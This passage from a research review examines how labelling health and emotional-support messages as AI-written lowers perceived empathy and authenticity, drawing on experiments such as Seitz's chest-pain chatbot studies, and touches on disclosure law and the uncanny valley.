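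The joint label matters most for ordinary care, because it describes what happens when a clinician sends a patient an edited AI draft through a portal such as MyChart. Reis and colleagues detected no difference between the "AI" and "AI plus doctor" labels on empathy or reliability. This is limited evidence, since the participants were imagining someone else's question and had no relationship with the doctor in the label. A patient who has known her doctor for ten years might well give the joint label more credit. Reis and colleagues also cite research in which people trusted a human and an AI working together significantly more when assured that the human would make the decisions.

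People's stated reluctance did not carry over to their behaviour, at least in the experiment's one small test of it. At the end, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% did so when the answers were attributed to a doctor, 19% when attributed to AI and 23% when attributed to both. These differences were not significant.

### How large is the effect?

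The penalty does not appear in every experiment. Festor and colleagues showed people relationship advice written by humans or GPT-4, under true or false labels. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no significant difference to any rating. Almost a third of the original participants could not recall which author they had been told about, which suggests that the label was easy to miss. The second experiment, with 500 people, therefore repeated the label on every page and added a small icon of a person or a robot. This time, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality (d = 0.26) and of emotional empathy, the sense that the author shares the feeling (d = 0.21). It had no significant effect on cognitive or motivational empathy.

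The researchers had picked the texts that earlier readers found most human, which may have weakened the effect. They also suggest that people may be getting used to AI. That is possible, but Zhao found the penalty as large as ever in data collected at the end of 2025.

| Experiment | What people rated | Label effect on empathy, as Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, study 1a | A reply to their own experience | 0.34 |
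| Zhao | A reply to their own experience | 0.47 |
| Reis and colleagues, study 1 | Medical advice to someone else | 0.27 |
| Reis and colleagues, study 2 | Medical advice to someone else | 0.21 or more |
| Festor and colleagues, study 1 | Relationship advice to someone else | None detected |
| Festor and colleagues, study 2 | Relationship advice to someone else | 0.21 for emotional empathy, none detected for the other kinds |

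The two largest effects come from the two experiments in which people had written about their own lives. Six experiments with different scales can't prove that this is why, but it is plausible, because people may care less about who comforts somebody else. If so, a frightened patient would mind the AI label more than most of the medical evidence suggests.

Even the larger estimates of the label's effect are well below 0.87, the margin by which chatbots outscore health professionals when raters don't know who wrote what. The label removes about a quarter to a half of that lead, though this comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different studies with different kinds of text.

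A few studies have compared who raters believe wrote a text with who actually wrote it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians guessed the author of psychological advice at about chance level, yet gave better ratings to the advice they believed an expert had written. The cause is uncertain here too, since clinicians may have assumed that good advice must come from an expert. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment in which human therapy transcripts overtook the AI ones on empathy, professionalism and factual correctness once readers knew the true authors, although factual correctness should not depend on who wrote the text.

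The review *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry, 2026) describes two opposing effects. People rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but they rate any text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. The review covers 23 studies, according to APS Observer's *Teaching*, and most of them are short. Few examine culture, loneliness or months of repeated use, so the evidence for the label effect comes mostly from first encounters. Nobody knows how a patient who has used the same chatbot for a year reacts to being reminded that it is a machine.

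### Choosing a human and preferring the machine's words

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who got which reply. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose the source themselves. In each round, they imagined a distressing situation, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then chose a card from either a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it.

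| Study | Participants | Rounds in which they chose the human | AI's lead in empathy ratings, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined situations, online adults | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2. Imagined situations, students | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3. Hand-picked human replies, students | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4. Own experiences, online adults | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

(The figure for study 1 is a combined score that also covers how comforted and cared for people felt.)

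People chose the human somewhat more often than the AI but then rated the AI's replies higher, a pattern Wenger and colleagues call the "AI empathy choice paradox". In the first study, participants chose the human in about eleven of twenty rounds, and a quarter of them chose the AI most of the time. The AI's lead in the ratings depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. Undergraduate research assistants wrote them in the first two studies. In the third, trained crisis volunteers and people the researchers had selected for their warmth wrote them, and the AI's lead fell by more than three quarters.

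The fourth study is the closest to real use. People described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for each, and a few hours later received replies to one or two of them, written for that situation by either ChatGPT or another participant. The AI's lead in the ratings was small but significant. Every reply carried its true label, so these ratings already include the penalty for the AI label. The AI did not reliably beat the high-quality human replies on how connected people felt to the responder or how authentic the reply felt.

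People's choice of the human deck may reflect whom they want to hear from, while their ratings reflect what they think of the text. A patient might reasonably want a person to know about the pain in her chest and still think the chatbot writes a better message.

### Why the name matters

The simplest explanation is that people think machines cannot feel. Psychologists describe the minds people attribute to others along two dimensions, agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel). People often credit AI with a good deal of agency and very little experience. If they do, they will believe a chatbot's "I feel your fear" is untrue, and it will lose more of its effect when labelled as AI than "that sounds frightening", which does not claim any feeling. Rubin's results for the different kinds of reply fit this explanation well.

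Anat Perry, a co-author of both Rubin's paper and Ong's review, has a different account. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) she proposes that human empathy tells the recipient something about the future: how close the other person is and whether they will be there next time. It can only do so if it is costly. An invented example shows the logic. Suppose a patient thinks there is an even chance that her new doctor will really look after her. Committed doctors send a long, kind message 80% of the time, and indifferent ones only 20% of the time, because it takes fifteen minutes to write. Once such a message arrives, the chance that the doctor is committed rises to

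(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If software writes the message in seconds, and indifferent doctors send it as often as committed ones, the same kind words don't help the patient judge which kind of doctor she has. The chance that hers is committed stays at 0.5.

The two accounts agree on most of the data, including the poor ratings of machine-written care, but they disagree about human messages written with a machine's help. On the simple account, such a message should lose little because its sender can feel, while on Perry's account it should lose a lot because it took little effort. The evidence leans towards Perry's account. Suspected AI help lowered the ratings of replies that people believed came from a human, and Reis's readers marked down "AI plus doctor" as much as AI alone. In a 2026 conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*,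 Perry reports experiments that varied how much effort people put in, and says that perceived human effort strongly predicts empathy, trust and support.

Other findings fit Perry's account less well. The partners in Rubin's studies were anonymous strangers with no future relationship to signal, yet the penalty still appeared. People who waited for a human just to read their story could expect no signal in return. The wish for someone with feelings to know what happened explains both results more directly, though Perry could answer that habits from real relationships carry over to strangers.

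In all four studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. If perceived effort were all that mattered, the AI label should not have lowered empathy ratings. The researchers note, however, that some participants may have answered as if the AI were a person. Perceived effort also predicted empathy ratings more strongly for human replies. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.00 extra points of empathy for a human and 0.59 for the AI.

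Neither theory explains why readers in Reis's study found advice less reliable under an AI label, and by as much as they found it less empathic, since reliability doesn't depend on feelings or commitment. Some of the penalty in medicine is therefore probably a general distrust of machine advice, including the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about one's own case. A chatbot might regain some trust by explaining how it used the patient's age, symptoms and history, even if its wording were no warmer.

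The AI label can also help. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran six studies with 3,341 people on minor upsets such as rudeness and social slights. Participants were less afraid of being judged when support came from an AI, and felt better afterwards as a result. They also expected little empathy from it, so its replies more often exceeded their expectations and the support seemed more effective. Raveendhran and Foulk caution that the findings may not extend to serious emotional troubles. Still, the reduced fear of judgment may help to explain why so many people take embarrassing health questions to a chatbot, even though the label makes its sympathy seem thin.

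### Honesty costs some warmth

If a clinic tells patients that a machine wrote a comforting message, it can expect them to find the message somewhat less warm. Based on Reis's figures, it can also expect them to be somewhat less willing to follow the advice, which matters more if the advice is to call an ambulance. A clinic that doesn't disclose the machine's role can avoid the loss of warmth as long as patients don't find out.

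Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to include a disclaimer when they use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. The message must also explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer goes at the start of a letter or email and stays visible throughout an online chat. The law exempts messages about appointments and bills, as well as any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed.

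Because of that exemption, a patient whose clinic's chatbot answers her message about chest pain will see the label above "I am sorry to hear that". If the same software drafts the sentence and her doctor reads and sends it, she need not see any label. The difference is reasonable because the doctor has checked the content and is responsible for it. But that check is for accuracy and does not address the label effect, which concerns who is sorry. Reis's joint label, which would describe this message truthfully, reduced perceived warmth as much as the plain AI label did, so clinics have an incentive to use the exemption. The law does not settle the separate ethical question of whether omitting the label deceives the patient.

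Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets 2 August 2026 as its starting date, requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. This covers a symptom chatbot but does not clearly cover a doctor's message that began as an AI draft, because the patient is dealing with the doctor. The Act's separate duty to disclose AI-written text applies to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which leaves out private letters.

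Not telling patients that AI drafted a message may also become less beneficial over time. Perry warned in Steigman's university release that people may come to assume every message is AI-generated. Patients who read about drafting tools could start to suspect their own doctor's kind sentences. Suspicion alone was associated with lower ratings in Rubin's studies, so doctors who write their own messages could be rated lower too.

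## Perceived authenticity: which comforting sentences sound false from a chatbot

In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, readers marked down replies labeled as AI only a little when the replies showed understanding, and more when they shared the feeling. The difference may come from perceived authenticity, which is how far a reader thinks a speaker is being true to what it is and not faking an identity or an attitude to please. A chatbot that writes "I feel sorry for you" makes a claim about itself that most readers believe is untrue, whereas one that asks "When did the pain start?" isn't pretending to be anything.

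### How researchers measure it

Psychologists call people authentic when they act in line with who they really are. People fall short of this when they pretend to be somebody else, or when they bend to what others want. Seitz turned these two failings into a scale for chatbots. Participants finish a conversation and then mark, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agree that the chatbot

- tried to pretend to be something it is not
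- had a credible way of interacting
- sometimes seemed to be faking
- sent messages that seemed put-on
- was play-acting just to please patients.

Agreeing that the chatbot was credible raises the score, and agreeing with any of the other statements lowers it.

Warmth and trust are measured separately from authenticity. For warmth, participants rate whether the chatbot was warm, kind and friendly. For trust, they respond to six statements, for example that they would not hesitate to follow its advice. Ratings of warmth and authenticity can move in opposite directions. A blunt surgeon may seem cold but completely authentic, while a shop assistant with a fixed smile may seem friendly but fake. Perceived empathy is closer to warmth than to authenticity, since a reader can give "I am sorry to hear that" a 4 out of 5 for empathy without believing the sympathy is real.

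The authenticity scale comes close to measuring whether people noticed that they were talking to a machine. A program that writes "I feel sorry for you" is, strictly speaking, pretending to be something it is not, so a lower score may only mean that participants know what a chatbot is. The score doesn't show whether they mind, which is why the link between authenticity and trust matters so much in the results below.

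### Mind perception

Mind perception theory, which the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner set out in 2007, predicts that some comforting sentences will sound false from a chatbot. It introduced the distinction between agency and experience, and it implies that claims to feel should be the hardest to believe.

Seitz combines this with the idea of a schema, the set of expectations people hold about a kind of thing. Most people expect a computer to be quick and competent but not to feel. A sentence that fits the schema passes without notice, and a sentence that clashes with it seems put-on. The four replies to the chest-pain patient ask for different amounts of mind:

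| Reply | What the chatbot would need for the reply to be true | Predicted authenticity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The ability to ask questions | High |
| Helping | An intention to help (agency) | As high as plain |
| Sympathetic | Sorrow for the patient (experience) | Low |
| Sharing | Understanding or feeling the patient's worry (mostly experience) | Low |

Klein, Moon and Picard programmed a computer to respond to frustrated users long before chatbots could write fluently. In 2002 they called sympathy perhaps the most problematic thing to build into a machine because "the computer is incapable of truly feeling anything the user might feel".

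### The chest-pain experiments

Seitz ran three experiments. The first two used the scripted symptom checker, and the third used a human doctor instead. The sharing version of the chatbot used lines such as "I can well understand your concerns" and "I can empathize well with your situation now". The sympathetic version used "I am sorry to hear that" and "I feel sorry for you". The helping version included "I will give my best to help you" and an invitation to come back at any time. The plain version had none of these lines.

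Before the main experiments, 177 people watched recordings of the four conversations and recognised the intended kind of empathy in each. They rated the plain chatbot's overall empathy 3.67 out of 7, the sympathetic one's 4.45, the sharing one's 4.57 and the helping one's 4.95. The three empathic versions did not differ significantly, so an offer of help seemed about as empathic as a statement of feeling.

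In the first experiment, 355 people read a description of the symptoms, imagined having them, and used one of the four chatbots on a mock health website. The chatbot had no name or picture. In the second, with 345 people, the chatbot was called Jan and shown with a photograph of a male doctor. In the third, 361 people watched a seven-minute video of a text conversation in which a human doctor sent a patient nearly the same lines. The table gives average ratings on the seven-point scales.

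| Reply | Nameless chatbot: warmth | Nameless chatbot: authenticity | "Jan": warmth | "Jan": authenticity | Human doctor: warmth | Human doctor: authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.22 | 5.45 | 4.57 | 4.97 | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| Helping | 4.78 | 4.90 | 5.03 | 4.82 | 5.54 | 5.02 |
| Sympathetic | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.96 | 4.22 | 5.71 | 4.96 |
| Sharing | 4.91 | 4.42 | 5.06 | 4.19 | 5.59 | 5.20 |

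With the nameless chatbot, every kind of empathy raised warmth and lowered authenticity. The standard errors imply that individual authenticity ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the sharing reply's loss of 1.02 points is a Cohen's d of roughly 0.8, a large effect. Its gain in warmth was about 0.6. Its average authenticity rating of 4.42 was still above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned toward seeing the sharing chatbot as authentic, but less strongly than the other groups did.

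The helping reply was not expected to reduce perceived authenticity, but it did, by 0.54 points. Seitz suggests that "I will give my best" implies an intention, and that people only half believe in a chatbot's intentions. The helping reply was still rated significantly more authentic than the sharing reply. Its difference from the sympathetic reply was smaller and fell just short of significance (p = 0.074).

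Giving the chatbot a name, Jan, and a face did little to make its expressions of feeling more believable. Participants in a small preliminary test rated Jan as more like a person than the nameless version (5.33 against 2.18). But the sharing and sympathetic replies still scored 0.78 and 0.75 points lower on authenticity than the plain reply, almost as large a drop as before. Across all four replies, Jan seemed slightly warmer than the nameless chatbot (4.90 against 4.72) and slightly less authentic (4.54 against 4.82). The helping reply no longer did significantly worse than the plain one, but this is weak support for offering help. The helping reply scored about the same in both experiments (4.90 and 4.82), and the gap closed because the plain reply lost half a point when the chatbot was given a doctor's photograph.

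When the same lines came from a human doctor, none of the three empathic versions differed significantly from the plain one in authenticity, and all three made the doctor seem warmer. The sharing reply lowered Jan's authenticity rating by 0.78 points and raised the doctor's by 0.12. That difference of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.28, so it is too large to be chance. This result supports mind perception theory and counts against the simpler explanation that "I am sorry to hear that" is a worn phrase that sounds insincere from anybody.

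The comparison calls for caution because participants held a conversation with the chatbots but only watched the doctor's on video. Seitz also excluded 61 people who thought the doctor was a chatbot, and they were the most likely to have found his lines mechanical.

### Why "backfires" is too strong

Seitz calls the loss of authenticity a backfiring effect. That fairly describes one of the two routes by which the chatbot's sentences influenced participants, but the overall effect on their willingness to use the chatbot again depends on both.

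The method is called mediation analysis. It estimates how much the wording changes an intermediate judgement, such as warmth, then how strongly that judgement goes with trust, and then how strongly trust goes with the intention to use the chatbot. Multiplying the three numbers gives the effect along that route, in points on the seven-point scale. For the sharing reply from the nameless chatbot:

through warmth: 0.68 × 0.36 × 0.87 ≈ +0.21

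through authenticity: −1.02 × 0.28 × 0.87 ≈ −0.25

So the reply made the chatbot 0.68 points warmer, each point of warmth went with 0.36 more points of trust, and each point of trust went with 0.87 more points of willingness to use it. The gain through warmth and the loss through authenticity almost cancel. The other two replies show much the same balance:

| Reply | Through warmth | Through authenticity | Sum |
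|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | +0.17 | −0.13 | +0.04 |
| Sympathetic | +0.22 | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| Sharing | +0.21 | −0.25 | −0.04 |

Warmth and authenticity also have small links to intention that do not go through trust. Including them changes the sum for the sharing reply from −0.04 to about −0.02. Consistent with these sums, the wording had no significant total effect on trust or on willingness to use the chatbot, named or unnamed. Based on these figures, if a clinic switched its symptom checker from plain questions to "I am sorry to hear that", patients would probably find it friendlier and a little more fake, and would use it about as often.

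Lost authenticity can't fully explain why comforting words didn't significantly increase trust or willingness to use the service. The human doctor's empathic lines made him seem warmer without making him seem less authentic, yet empathy had no significant total effect on either outcome for him. The effects may simply be small. For the doctor too, the effect through warmth was only about 0.2 points, and a difference of that size is easy to miss with around 90 people in each group.

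Seitz assigned the wording at random, so its effects on warmth and authenticity are causal. The links among warmth, authenticity, trust and intention are correlations, because participants rated all four in the same questionnaire. Someone who likes the idea of health chatbots will probably rate one highly on everything. When the analysis of the first experiment controls for general attitudes and perceived risk, the indirect effect through warmth shrinks from +0.21 to about +0.09, and the one through authenticity from −0.25 to about −0.12. General attitudes correlated with trust at 0.59, while the choice of comforting sentence had no detectable overall relation to trust.

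### How far the result carries

The participants were mostly young, with an average age of 26 in the two chatbot experiments and 29 in the third. Seitz recruited them through survey platforms and a university's system for the first experiment, and by convenience sampling for the second. An older patient with a heart condition might react more positively or more negatively.

The participants imagined their chest pain. Someone imagining pain can attend to the style of the replies, while someone who fears a heart attack may not care whether the chatbot's sympathy is real, or may find it insulting. Participants also only said whether they would use the chatbot for their next medical assessment, and nobody checked whether they did.

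The scripts probably made the lines sound worse. The chatbot sent "I feel sorry for you" as a fixed reply to a button press, and it was one of three or four such sentences in a short exchange, so it may well have been a message that "seemed put-on". Seitz suggests that the same words might feel more authentic if the chatbot sent them only after correctly recognising the user's emotion.

The sharing chatbot's lines also never made a claim as strong as "I feel your fear". Strictly, "I can well understand your concerns" expresses cognitive empathy. The low authenticity score therefore applies to sentences about the chatbot's own understanding of the patient's worry, so avoiding the verb "feel" may not be enough to prevent a low score. None of the four chatbots used a sentence such as "that sounds frightening", which doesn't refer to the chatbot.

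### Experiments that point the other way

Seitz and Bekmeier-Feuerhahn (2021), in *Empathic Healthcare Chatbots*, had already found the same tension with 403 people and five diagnosis chatbots, each with a different type of empathy. Emotional expressions increased social presence, the sense of dealing with somebody rather than something, but lowered authenticity. Caring behaviour lowered social presence and increased authenticity. Both judgements affected how much people liked the chatbot, and their effects worked against each other.

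The best-known result in favour of sympathetic chatbots comes from Liu and Sundar's *Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?* (2018), which tested a chatbot that gave medical information about a sensitive personal issue. In the first experiment, 158 people read a dialogue between the chatbot and a user, and in the second, 88 people talked to a working chatbot. People preferred expressions of sympathy and empathy to advice without emotion. According to *Empathetic machines favored by skeptics but might creep out believers*, Penn State's account of the second experiment, the sympathetic chatbot wrote "I am sorry to hear that", the cognitive one "That issue can be quite disturbing", and the affective one "I understand your anxiety about the situation". Sympathy and affective empathy worked best. Sundar thought the cognitive version was too detached and too close to the stereotype of a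 machine.

This conflicts with the chest-pain experiments less than it seems to. Seitz's sharing chatbot used almost the same sentence as "I understand your anxiety", although the two papers classify it differently. In both cases it made the chatbot more appealing as a source of support. Liu and Sundar's main result concerns how supportive the replies felt, which is much closer to warmth than to authenticity. Their 88 participants were also divided among four chatbots, or about 22 per version, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain.

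Liu and Sundar found that people who doubted that machines can feel liked a chatbot's sympathy more than people who thought machines might have emotions. This challenges mind perception theory. If sympathy sounds false because machines cannot feel, the sceptics should like it least. Those who thought machines might have emotions reacted badly, a response similar to the unease behind the uncanny valley. Liu's explanation was that the sceptics, who were the majority, took the sentences "as courtesies". Someone who reads "I am sorry to hear that" as good manners, like the "thank you" on a ticket machine, does not take it as a claim about feelings that could be false.

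A participant might accept a sympathetic sentence as polite but, when asked on a questionnaire, agree that the chatbot was pretending to be something it isn't. If so, the authenticity scores may overstate how much sympathy bothers people during a conversation.

Two more recent experiments disagree about the effect of expressing feeling rather than understanding. In *Cognitive vs. emotional empathy* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a health-assistant chatbot that expressed emotional empathy produced more satisfaction and a stronger intention to use it than one that expressed cognitive empathy. Social presence partly explained the effect, and men and women responded alike. *Does AI-Driven Empathy Work in Healthcare Marketing?* (Kim, Kim and Chung, 2026) found that affective empathy lowered perceived authenticity, which in turn lowered satisfaction, the feeling of being understood, and intentions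 to return and follow the advice.

One difference is that Jiang and colleagues looked at social presence, through which emotional language helps, while Kim and colleagues looked at authenticity, through which it hurts. The 2021 experiment suggests that both effects occur at once. Whether emotional language helps overall would then depend on how strong each effect is for a particular illness, script and group of people, and small changes could reverse the result.

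### Illnesses that carry a stigma

Kim and colleagues also varied whether the illness was stigmatised, meaning that patients fear blame or contempt for having it, as many do with a sexually transmitted infection. Participants encountered a chatbot that expressed no empathy, cognitive empathy or affective empathy. They viewed the chatbot without empathy most favourably when the illness was stigmatised, but cognitive empathy was more effective when it was not.

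Chest pain carries little stigma, so on this evidence "that sounds frightening" would be a better choice for our patient than either "I feel your fear" or questions alone. Someone asking about a genital rash might prefer questions alone. A possible reason is fear of judgment, which Raveendhran and Foulk found to be lower with an AI. A chatbot that seems to have feelings may also seem able to disapprove, so expressing emotion could remove the advantage that brought the patient to it.

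The earlier work does not fit this pattern well. Liu and Sundar studied a sensitive personal issue, whose subject matter Sundar's team described as health and sexuality, and found that sympathy did better than advice alone. The results may differ because sensitive issues are not always stigmatised, and eight years of using chatbots may also have changed what people expect from them. Until somebody repeats the comparison, the advice to drop comfort for stigmatised illnesses rests on a single experiment.

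### Does it hold for current models?

Patients in 2026 seldom read a sentence as bare as "I feel sorry for you". Branch and Covaci's *Who Cares?* (2026) compared how two assistants built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 replied to the same messages. One was told to be warm and acknowledge the user's feelings first, and the other to stay neutral and keep to the task. When a user complained about an unclear rejection letter, the warm assistant replied "I'm sorry you're dealing with that", mentioned that the letter explained nothing, and offered to go through it. The sympathy took up one clause and referred to something the user had written. This is much closer to recognizing the user's state, as Seitz recommended, than to delivering a line at a fixed point in a script.

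Branch and Covaci argue that warm wording raises expectations about what the system will do, though they did not test how users reacted. Their warm assistant told a user in crisis, "I can stay with you in this conversation", which implies company that the software can't provide once the session ends. This suggests another possible explanation for why Seitz's helping chatbot lost authenticity. People can doubt a promise as well as a feeling, and "feel free to contact me again any time" is a promise from a chatbot that may not remember them.

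Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tested generated replies in live conversation. Their 115 participants knew they were talking to an AI and had over 2,000 exchanges with a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. The researchers varied the chatbot's cognitive and affective empathy separately between minimal, medium and maximal for 57 participants, and its warmth and competence for the other 58.

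Raising affective empathy from minimal to maximal made the chatbot seem about half a point more human on a seven-point scale but did not increase trust or usefulness. Raising cognitive empathy increased trust by half a point and usefulness by 0.87. In both cases, nearly all of the gain came between minimal and medium empathy. Competence had a much larger effect on trust, which rose by 2.3 points from minimal to maximal competence, compared with 0.6 for warmth.

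These results are consistent with a cautious reading of the chest-pain experiments. Claims to share a feeling neither damaged nor built trust. Kadambi and colleagues did not measure authenticity, so it is unclear whether gains and losses cancelled out or people ignored the emotional language. Their participants were also about 21 years old on average and talked about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, not their own symptoms.

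Generated text may be weakest at conveying shared feeling, even when readers don't know its source. Festor and colleagues asked people to rate relationship advice written by GPT-4 and by humans. GPT-4 scored higher on overall quality, cognitive empathy (4.08 against 3.56 out of 5) and motivational empathy (4.23 against 3.92), but not on whether the writer "seems to experience similar emotions or situations". On that question, readers with no information about the author gave GPT-4's texts 3.30 and the human texts 3.47, which is not a significant difference.

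Readers who judge only the text can rate a chatbot's writing as more authentic than a person's. Festor and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Osborne and Bailey, in which people rated ChatGPT's advice on subjects such as travel, money and relationships as more authentic than advice from humans. Their preference for ChatGPT's advice shrank once they learned its source. This is consistent with authenticity depending partly on fluent, specific writing and partly on beliefs about the writer. A better model can improve the writing, but it doesn't change the belief that a machine has no feelings.

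Some users seem to find comfort in a chatbot even though they know it isn't human. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* collected accounts from people who had turned to ChatGPT for emotional support. Some found the conversation authentic and human-like, while others felt cared for despite knowing that nobody was there. Writing about his father's death, a 20-year-old man said that ChatGPT had responded more like "a human who genuinely cared", and that he opened up more because he didn't feel he was a burden. In the same sentence, he said it felt as if no real human was behind the messages. These people had chosen to seek comfort from a chatbot, so their accounts are weak evidence of how patients would react if they wanted a diagnosis and got sympathy along with it.

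Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing behaviour in a small study, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*. They gave 13 people three versions of a WhatsApp coach for physical activity over six weeks, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They instructed one version not to be empathetic and let another express whatever empathy the model produced by itself. The third looked for cues in the user's messages, such as "I could have done better", and responded to them as health professionals do.

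Participants struggled to tell the chatbot versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. But the more empathic versions were associated with a larger average increase in step counts, and people's intention to follow the advice rose faster with the most empathic version than with the one without empathy. If these results hold up, questionnaires about a single conversation may miss the effects of comfort over several weeks, and people who don't notice a chatbot's empathy can hardly object that it is fake. However, the study had only 13 participants, so a few unusually active weeks could have produced the difference in steps, and Li and colleagues collected their measures through questionnaires.

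## The uncanny valley: whether the idea fits comforting text

Readers who find a chatbot's sympathy fake may also find it creepy. The usual explanation for creepiness in machines is the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that liking for an artificial being drops sharply when it is almost, but not quite, human, and recovers as it becomes even more human. If this also explains why patients dislike hearing "I feel your fear" from a chatbot, then a chatbot that sounded human enough would avoid the problem. But more human wording won't help if patients simply don't believe that a machine can feel.

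### Mori's curve

The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the idea in a 1970 essay, now available in an authorised translation as *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012). His graph plots affinity, roughly a feeling of closeness and familiarity, against human likeness. An industrial robot arm is near zero on both, and a toy robot with a face and legs is halfway up the first hill. Affinity keeps rising with likeness until just short of full likeness, where it drops below zero and the object becomes eerie. It then rises to a second peak, where healthy living people are.

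Mori's example of an object near the bottom of the valley is a prosthetic hand that looks real at first. Someone shakes it, notices the cold, limp grip, and loses all affinity for it. Movement makes the hills higher and the valley deeper. One robot built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial face muscles and could smile, but the smile became creepy when slowed to half speed. People can see or touch all of Mori's examples, and none of them involves a machine's choice of words.

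Mori's graph originally rested only on his own experience and conjecture, as Mara, Appel and Gnambs point out in a meta-analysis of later research. Experiments since then have given mixed results, and they are hard to compare because Mori's word for affinity, *shinwakan*, has no exact English equivalent. Ratajczyk, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the uncanny valley, lists studies that measured it as warmth, likability, acceptance or comfort. Other researchers measure eeriness. On a widely used questionnaire by Ho and MacDorman, raters place a character between pairs of opposite words on a seven-point scale. For a chatbot, the choice of measure could decide the result, because someone may find a message both warm and unsettling.

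### The uncanny valley of mind

In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed that a humanlike robot is unnerving because its looks suggest a mind that can feel, which people don't expect of a machine. They tested this in three small experiments with people recruited at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants rated how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

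| Experiment | What participants saw or read about | Average unease |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (120 people) | A robot filmed from behind, with its wiring showing | 1.32 |
| 1 | The same robot with its lifelike face showing | 1.77 |
| 2 (45 people) | A powerful but otherwise normal computer | 1.22 |
| 2 | A computer that can plan and control itself | 1.36 |
| 2 | A computer that can feel hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |
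| 3 (44 people) | A normal man | 1.88 |
| 3 | A man who cannot plan or set goals | 1.98 |
| 3 | A man who cannot feel pain, pleasure or fear | 2.88 |

The computer in the second experiment had no face or body, yet a description of its feelings unsettled people far more than the robot's face did. Gray and Wegner concluded that any machine that seems to feel may be unnerving, and gave as an example "a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions". The third experiment found that people, by contrast, become unnerving when they seem unable to feel.

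The result for that computer is weak evidence about chatbots. Gray and Wegner told participants as a fact that the computer had feelings, and participants accepted it, rating its capacity to feel at 4.53 out of 5. A patient who reads "I feel your fear" has only the chatbot's own claim to go on. The effect was also suspiciously large, with a difference of more than four standard deviations between the feeling computer and the normal one, in groups of about fifteen people who read a short description.

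In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) studied a situation closer to that of a patient receiving comfort. They put 92 people into a virtual reality scene in which two digital characters talked. According to ZME Science, the woman complained about having too little free time and about a friend who was late, and the man expressed sympathy. Everyone saw the same recording, and the researchers varied only whether they said that humans or computers controlled the characters and whether the characters followed a script or acted on their own. People found the scene significantly eerier when they thought the characters were artificial intelligences acting on their own. They rated the characters as about equally human-looking and attractive in every version, so appearance doesn't explain the difference.

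Two later projects reached different results on how much a machine's supposed mind matters. For *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues ran four online experiments with written descriptions of robots. Robots described as able to feel seemed eerier than robots described as able to plan, much as in Gray and Wegner's work. Ratajczyk's team had 116 people play a conversational game in virtual reality with a character that looked like either a robot or a human, and told them that either an AI or another user controlled it. The robot-like character seemed eerier, but the supposed mind made no significant difference to eeriness. People liked the characters better when looks and mind matched, with a robot body for the AI and a human body for the user. A game may give people less reason to think about a character's feelings than a scene in which one character comforts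 another.

### What a valley in text would look like

None of these experiments traced a valley. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviews 53 studies of eeriness and trust and sets out minimum conditions for demonstrating a valley, drawn from earlier reviews. A study must include at least three levels of human likeness (five in a stricter version), and people must rate that likeness separately. It must also measure eeriness and find a dip just short of full likeness that clearly departs from a straight line. Gray and Wegner's experiments don't meet these conditions. Mori's curve also requires a recovery after the dip.

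This example shows why the number of levels matters. Suppose a researcher writes five replies to the patient with chest pain, ranging from "Symptom recorded" to one that nobody could distinguish from a kind doctor's. Readers then rate how eerie each reply is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Pattern | Reply 1 (least human) | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 (most human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
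| Steady rise | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

In the first pattern, eeriness rises sharply at the fourth reply and then disappears, so the remedy would be better writing. In the second, every step towards human wording makes the replies eerier. A researcher who tested only the second and fourth replies would find the fourth eerier in both cases and couldn't tell the patterns apart.

### The medical evidence

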